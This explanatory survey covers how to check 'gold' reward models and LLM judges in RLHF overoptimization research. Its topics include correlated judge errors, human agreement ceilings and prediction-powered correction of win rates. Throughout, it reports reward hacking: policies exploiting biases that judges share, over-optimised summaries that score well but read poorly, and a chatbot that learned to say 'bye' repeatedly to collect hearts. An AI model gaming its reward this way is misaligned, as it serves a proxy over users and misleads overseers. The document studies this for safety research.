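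The evidence is too weak to show that the gold score was wrong. The two-proxy result comes from only two training runs, whose win rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The measures also differ, since a few much better responses can raise an average score even if most responses lose their comparisons. The judges may also have disliked long answers more than people would. But a researcher who had only the averaged gold score would have recommended the minimum without knowing that the two measures disagreed.

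A bias shared by the gold model and the judge is harder to notice, because if both favour long answers, they will agree. *ODIN* (2024) warns that a policy can learn to exploit biases that its reward model shares with an LLM judge. The paper therefore plots judged quality against average length for each method. If one method beats another at the same length, a shared preference for length can't explain the win, although another shared preference could.

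### From agreement to validity

When two models choose between the same two responses and disagree, exactly one of them differs from what people prefer. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

$$\text{average error} = \frac{\text{share of pairs with disagreement}}{2} + \text{share of pairs on which both are wrong}$$

The two Skywork models disagreed on 8.6% of pairs, so their average error was at least 4.3%. The agreement figure doesn't show how often both were wrong on the same pair. If their errors were independent, 91.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 95.5% of the time. But the Llama-based model matched only 77% of Arena votes. If both models had that accuracy on the pairs used here, they would both be wrong on about 18% of them, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. The 18% is only an illustration, because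 the Arena votes concern different responses and one person's vote isn't always the majority's.

The gold score and the 31B Gemma judge disagreed on 13.6% of pairs, so the gold score was wrong and the judge right on at most that many. A quirk of the Skywork project therefore probably doesn't decide a large share of ordinary comparisons, unless Gemma shares the quirk. We can't tell from this agreement how often all the models are wrong together.

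Studies with human labels suggest that models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed why school students had made errors in maths tutoring dialogues. The models' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus on the same 100 items was 0.52 to 0.60. The models' consensus label had an agreement of 0.57 with the human consensus, no better than the best single model.

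*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same result for legal reasoning. Its three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than its human annotators did, which the study attributes to a pattern the models share rather than to human judgment.

Averaging several models is least useful when their errors lean in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared judges from four companies with a strict clinician on 50 answers. Together, the four judges were too lenient 54 times and too strict 11 times. Adding another lenient judge would have made the panel look more certain without making it more accurate. The choice of human standard also matters, because the two independent clinicians agreed only moderately (κ = 0.47).

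Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure independence either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a reward model benchmark. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the variance formula in the previous section, they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models.

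A larger panel gave a similar result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these shared errors may be wrong labels in the benchmark rather than mistakes by the judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on another 4% of pairs. The judges would then appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random had little effect, but they used weaker judges with 63% accuracy, whose own mistakes far outnumber any wrong labels. The 0.56 figure could therefore overstate how much the best judges' real mistakes overlap.

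*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in a much larger sample, that more accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. So a researcher who picks judges from different companies could still unknowingly pick near-copies.

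These shared errors affect which models a judge rates highly. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, and it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In gold-model experiments, the policies are usually much weaker than the judge, so shared errors would tend to make the policies' answers look better than they are.

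Using different kinds of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that their errors were correlated. The study lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data couldn't show which were responsible. Checking a reward model with an LLM judge, as Wang and colleagues did, could miss errors for the same reasons.

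### Repeating a result with a second gold standard

A second gold standard can also be used to replicate a result. Reporting results separately for each gold model shows which conclusions depend on the choice of model, which an averaged score hides. Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment on overoptimization with AlpacaFarm's gold model and open Pythia proxies, and found similar trends for proxy size and amount of data. Those trends are therefore probably not peculiar to OpenAI's models. However, they had to flip a quarter of the labels to make overoptimization easy to see with best-of-n, so the replication supports the general trends better than the size of the decline.

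*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) used GPT-4 as an outside judge to look for policies that had exploited the gold model. It called a policy "hacked" if the policy's results improved according to the gold model but got worse according to GPT-4. This test catches a bias only if GPT-4 doesn't share it. When a policy was hacked, the study still treated the gold model's verdicts as accurate within the experiment, while accepting that they would no longer match human preferences.

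Yang and colleagues apply a finer version of the test to responses graded against a list of criteria. They count how many criteria the training judge marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects. This count excludes criteria that both judges wrongly accept.

*CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper from another field, evaluates systems that extract descriptions of datasets from scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the reference answers, and human raters reviewed them. The researchers then replicated this process for 10 papers with drafts from GPT-5.4.

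| System | Score against answers drafted by Sonnet 4.5 | Score against answers drafted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

Each model scored far higher against answers it had drafted, even though three people had reviewed every answer. The researchers removed both models from the ranking and concluded that the order of the remaining systems reflected real quality. The second gold standard revealed the bias because the first model hadn't drafted its answers. If both standards had started from Sonnet's drafts, they would have agreed closely and both would have favoured Sonnet.

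Reward models with separate origins can disagree much more than the two Skywork models did. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model on responses from a small Qwen model. Their rank correlation was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. An average of the two scores on those prompts would therefore include at least one that must be a poor guide to what people prefer, and the scores alone don't show which.

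Afrin and Shihab also derive a better use for two gold standards than averaging them. Let $e$ be a proxy's true error on a response, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the two gold standards. Measured against each standard in turn, the proxy's error appears to be $e - \eta_1$ and $e - \eta_2$. If the gold errors are independent of the proxy's, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(e - \eta_1) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_1) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(e - \eta_1,\, e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2)$$

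When a proxy is compared with a single gold standard, the standard's own noise makes the proxy look worse than it is. Using two standards removes that noise from the estimate, as long as their errors are unrelated. In a simulation where the proxy's true error variance was 0.625, one very noisy standard gave an estimate of 1.626, while two standards with independent errors gave 0.623.

Two gold models trained on the same preference data violate the condition, because $\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2)$ is no longer zero. Training the proxies on gold labels violates the other, because a proxy that inherits a gold model's bias has an error related to that bias. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend combining standards that work by different mechanisms, such as a learned judge and, where the task allows one, an exact check of the answer.

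## How can a gold model be checked against people?

Stories, summaries and advice can't be checked exactly the way maths and code can, so researchers have to ask people to judge the same responses as the gold model and see where the verdicts differ. People disagree with one another, so researchers first have to decide whose judgment the gold model should match and work out how closely any model could match it.

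### How often a perfect model would agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had contractors compare short summaries of Reddit posts. Two contractors chose the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers agreed 73% of the time on one set of pairs, and about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Many of their disagreements therefore seem to have come from details that one of them had missed, although people also give way in discussion.

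As with InstructGPT's contractors, this agreement rate doesn't determine how often a perfect model would match one contractor's label. The model would match it 72% of the time if disagreement were concentrated on toss-ups, and 83% if it were spread evenly over all pairs. Adding a third rater wouldn't distinguish these cases, because with two options the agreement rate between two raters already determines how often three are unanimous. Four raters, however, would all agree on 51% of pairs in the first case and 48% in the second, a difference that about a thousand pairs could reveal.

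*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, had raters choose among three options and assumes that their errors are split evenly between the two wrong ones. The raters agreed with one another 71.7% of the time, which under this assumption means that each was right 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with the raters 60.3% of the time would then be right 68.9% of the time. Raw agreement can therefore understate a model's accuracy, but the size of the correction depends on the assumption about raters' errors.

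A reward model also reduces disagreement to a single number. Suppose 60% of people want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the brief answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if each person were undecided and picked the brief answer six times in ten. In the first case, a gold model that matches the average perfectly still contradicts 40% of people on every such pair.

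The average covers only the people researchers chose to ask. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, trained contractors to judge summaries the same way, and fired the weakest performers. A gold model trained on such labels reflects the judgments of a small group that researchers selected partly for agreeing with them.

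Reward models agree least with people on items where people disagree most with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 95.1 on RewardBench, had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human ratings on 500 items. On the 325 items that divided raters most, the correlation was 0.11. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because average ratings are noisier when raters disagree.

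Some labels may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research from the 1960s in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Raters may also interpret the same question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative, comforting or practical. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Whether a gold model matches the majority on those prompts depends on which raters are included. The problem is probably smaller for plain differences in quality, where Ghafouri and colleagues expect most people to have stable preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out contractors with low agreement didn't improve their reward model.

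### People's verdicts on optimised responses

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with drift penalties ranging from weak to strong. Contractors then compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while contractors liked the summaries less, until its predictions and their preferences were negatively correlated. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and poor, though they still conveyed the gist.

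This experiment is direct human evidence of overoptimization, but its policies were trained against the reward model being tested. A gold model usually only scores the results, so a policy exploits the gold model's weaknesses mainly where the proxy has inherited them. The experiment still shows that a reward model trained on human choices can rank policies in the wrong order.

The same study measured agreement on individual pairs, with both summaries in a pair coming from one policy.

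| Policy that wrote the summaries | 6.7B reward model agrees with a contractor | Two contractors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, before optimisation | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B, before optimisation | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B, after optimisation | 62.3% | 60.4% |

After optimisation, the reward model's agreement with contractors fell by seven points and agreement between contractors fell by ten, so the pairs had probably become harder to judge. The last figure for agreement between contractors is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.9 points. To tell whether a gold model has become less accurate, researchers need to measure human agreement on the same optimised responses.

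Pairs drawn from a single policy can also miss a bias that affects all of its outputs. If optimisation makes every summary longer and the reward model overrates length, most of the extra reward cancels within each pair but still raises the policy's average score. A check therefore also needs pairs that compare outputs from the optimised policy with outputs from the policy before optimisation.

Dubois and colleagues compared a whole simulated experiment with its human counterpart. They created 13 simulated annotators by prompting language models in different ways, and flipped a quarter of the labels used for training. They trained policies on these labels and had the simulated annotators judge the results, then repeated the training and judging with crowd workers. The simulated and human rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.98 across all systems and 0.94 across the six the team had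 trained.

The win rates matched less well than the rankings. The simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 61.4% of the time, while people preferred them 52.9% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 79.0% and 69.8%. The gap was more serious for a policy optimised in the simulation. PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% with simulated annotators as judges. When people judged the best PPO policy from the simulation, it won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting policy. PPO reached 55% when the researchers trained with human labels. The simulated results were therefore right that PPO was a good method, but they overstated the quality of the policy trained in the simulation.

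The simulation reproduced overoptimization only with added noise. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Yet when this prompt supplied both the training labels and the evaluations, the policies showed no overoptimization, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. With the 13 annotators and the flipped labels, win rates rose and then fell, as they did with people. Flipped labels alone also seemed to produce some decline. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the proxy worse and so easier to exploit.

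A scorer can therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still give a misleading overoptimization curve. Adding random label flips until the curve resembles the human one doesn't prove that both fall for the same reason, because people's mistakes are often systematic. In addition, the validation covered prompted language models, not the 7B AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues later used as gold.

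Recent studies have compared human judgments with LLM judges or training rewards more often than with separate gold models, although the human votes behind Preference Proxy Evaluations do cover trained policies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy trained by reinforcement learning with its starting point. By majority vote, four LLM judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. Human raters gave it 50.7% wins, about 41% ties and 8.7% losses. If only wins count, the judges rated the trained policy 13 points higher than people did. If a tie counts as half a win, the gap shrinks to four points, and if ties are excluded, people rated the policy slightly higher than the judges did. The sample was small and the raters weren't experts, but the example shows that a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing how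 ties were counted.

A reward can also correlate well with human ratings but have a very different average. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates educational web pages, compared the system's training reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The rank correlation was 0.75, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25. Some pages came from a small model before reinforcement learning and the others from a large model, so part of the correlation may reflect the easy distinction between weak and strong pages.

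### What to collect along a training run

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward model needs to be reliable on the responses that optimisation leads to. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of the reward model's scores. In one of the paper's simulations, drawing more responses eventually made the selected ones worse, even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Such failures were rare on real tasks with checkable answers, and all of them occurred in code generation. Average agreement is therefore often a fair guide, but it can miss the failures that matter most to an experiment on overoptimisation.

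The studies above suggest a procedure for checking a gold model:

1. Save responses to the same held-out prompts from the starting policy and from several points in training, including the gold score's peak and a point well past it. Do this for every remedy under comparison.
2. Draw pairs at random, mostly setting a trained policy's response against the starting policy's. If some kinds of pair need extra labels, record each pair's chance of selection and give the likelier ones less weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights when earlier results determine which models people compare next.
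3. Hide which policy wrote each response, randomise the order and allow ties. Have at least four people judge some of the pairs, to estimate the best possible accuracy, and show some pairs twice to test consistency.
4. At each point, calculate the win rate by human choice and by gold score, the gap between them, and the agreement between people.
5. Repeat the comparison with length and format held constant.

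To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices between two summaries from the ratio of their lengths and the policies that wrote them. They estimated that at equal length, the preference for their 6.7B policy over the Reddit users' summaries would fall by about five points, to roughly 65%. Fitting the same model to the gold model's choices would show whether it gives length more weight than people do, and including lists or bold type as predictors would extend the test to format. Tests that change one feature at a time can identify a bias, but this comparison estimates how much the bias affects the policies in the experiment.

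How the gap changes during training matters more than its average. If the gold model overstates the win rate by 8 points throughout, the curve keeps its shape. But if the gap grows from 0 to 8 points while the gold win rate stays at 70%, the policy is getting worse.

This check costs far less than replacing the gold model with people. Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $242 for 805 comparisons, or about 30 cents each. At that rate, having three people judge 500 pairs at each of four points would cost about $1,800. Expert raters would cost more.

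### Correcting a gold score with a few hundred labels

The same labels can correct the gold model's win rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Let $f$ be 1 if the gold model picks the trained policy's response and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ record a person's choice in the same way. With $N$ pairs that only the gold model has judged and $m$ that a person has also judged, the corrected win rate is

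$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

The first term is the gold model's win rate on the large set. The second is its average overstatement on the labelled set.

Suppose the gold model gives the trained policy a 70% win rate on 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, drawn the same way, the win rate is again 70% when the gold model judges but 62% when people do. The gold model overstates the win rate by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 62%.

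The error bar depends on how often the gold model and people choose differently. Suppose they do so on 24% of the labelled pairs: on 16% only the gold model picks the trained policy, and on 8% only people do. The variance of $f - y$ is then 0.24 − 0.08², or 0.234, and the variance of $f$ is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.234}{500} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.043$$

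The corrected win rate is therefore 62%, give or take 4.3 points. Without the correction, a researcher would have wrongly reported 70%, with a margin of error of only 0.9 points.

However, the 500 human labels alone would also have given 62% with a margin of 4.3 points, so the gold model's 10,000 verdicts did not improve the estimate here. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a version of the formula that multiplies $f$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only human labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the formula above. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than human labels alone, but researchers have to estimate that weight from the data. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for the same win rates and three levels of disagreement.

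| Pairs on which gold model and people differ | Human labels alone | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 24% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 36% | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the scorer's judgments and people's. In the table, that comes to about 56%, 23% and 4%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of individual human preferences, which would save only about 9% of the labels with the win rates in this example. A gold model that matches single votes about as well as GPT-5.2 would therefore replace few human votes, and the correction is useful mainly because it removes the bias.

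A small sample may not distinguish between remedies with similar win rates. With 500 labels for each of two remedies and a margin of 3.8 points on each, the margin on the difference is about 5.3 points if the samples are independent, which is too wide to separate a 62% win rate from 65%. The formula for the margin also assumes a reasonably large labelled sample. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method with labels for only 5% of benchmark questions, and the method's intervals contained the true value roughly 89% to 95% of the time.

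The labelled pairs must also be representative of the pairs that the correction applies to. An 8-point overstatement early in training could be larger or smaller by the end of the run, so each checkpoint needs its own labels. The correction adjusts only the average. Individual gold scores keep their bias, and so do any proxies trained on them.

### When the raters are misled

Prediction-powered inference corrects the gold score towards whatever the raters chose, including their mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's chatbot and showed how a policy can exploit people's reactions as well as a model's scores. They trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a response a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change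 in how often users gave hearts.

The researchers then optimised policies for this score alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. The most strongly optimised policy received 28% more hearts than the baseline. But the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The policy's helpfulness score also fell by 16%. Average length hardly changed, so checking length alone would not have revealed the problem.

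A count of real users' hearts would also have ranked the most optimised policy first. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a better answer, which is the label-to-intent gap. Comparing the reward model with the hearts could not have revealed that mistake.

Better conditions for raters can narrow that gap. Stiennon and colleagues had contractors write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, so that they would catch ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues got a 3.2-point gain from annotators who had written guidance, search engines and chatbots. The guidance alone accounted for 1.1 points, so about two thirds of the gain came with the tools.

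A check on a gold model could have one group of people judge pairs of responses quickly and another judge the same pairs with time and tools. It could also include questions with known answers, such as Wang and colleagues' questions about invented laws and towns. If the quick group agrees with the gold model and the informed group doesn't, the gold model has learned people's first impressions accurately, and collecting more quick labels won't correct the model.
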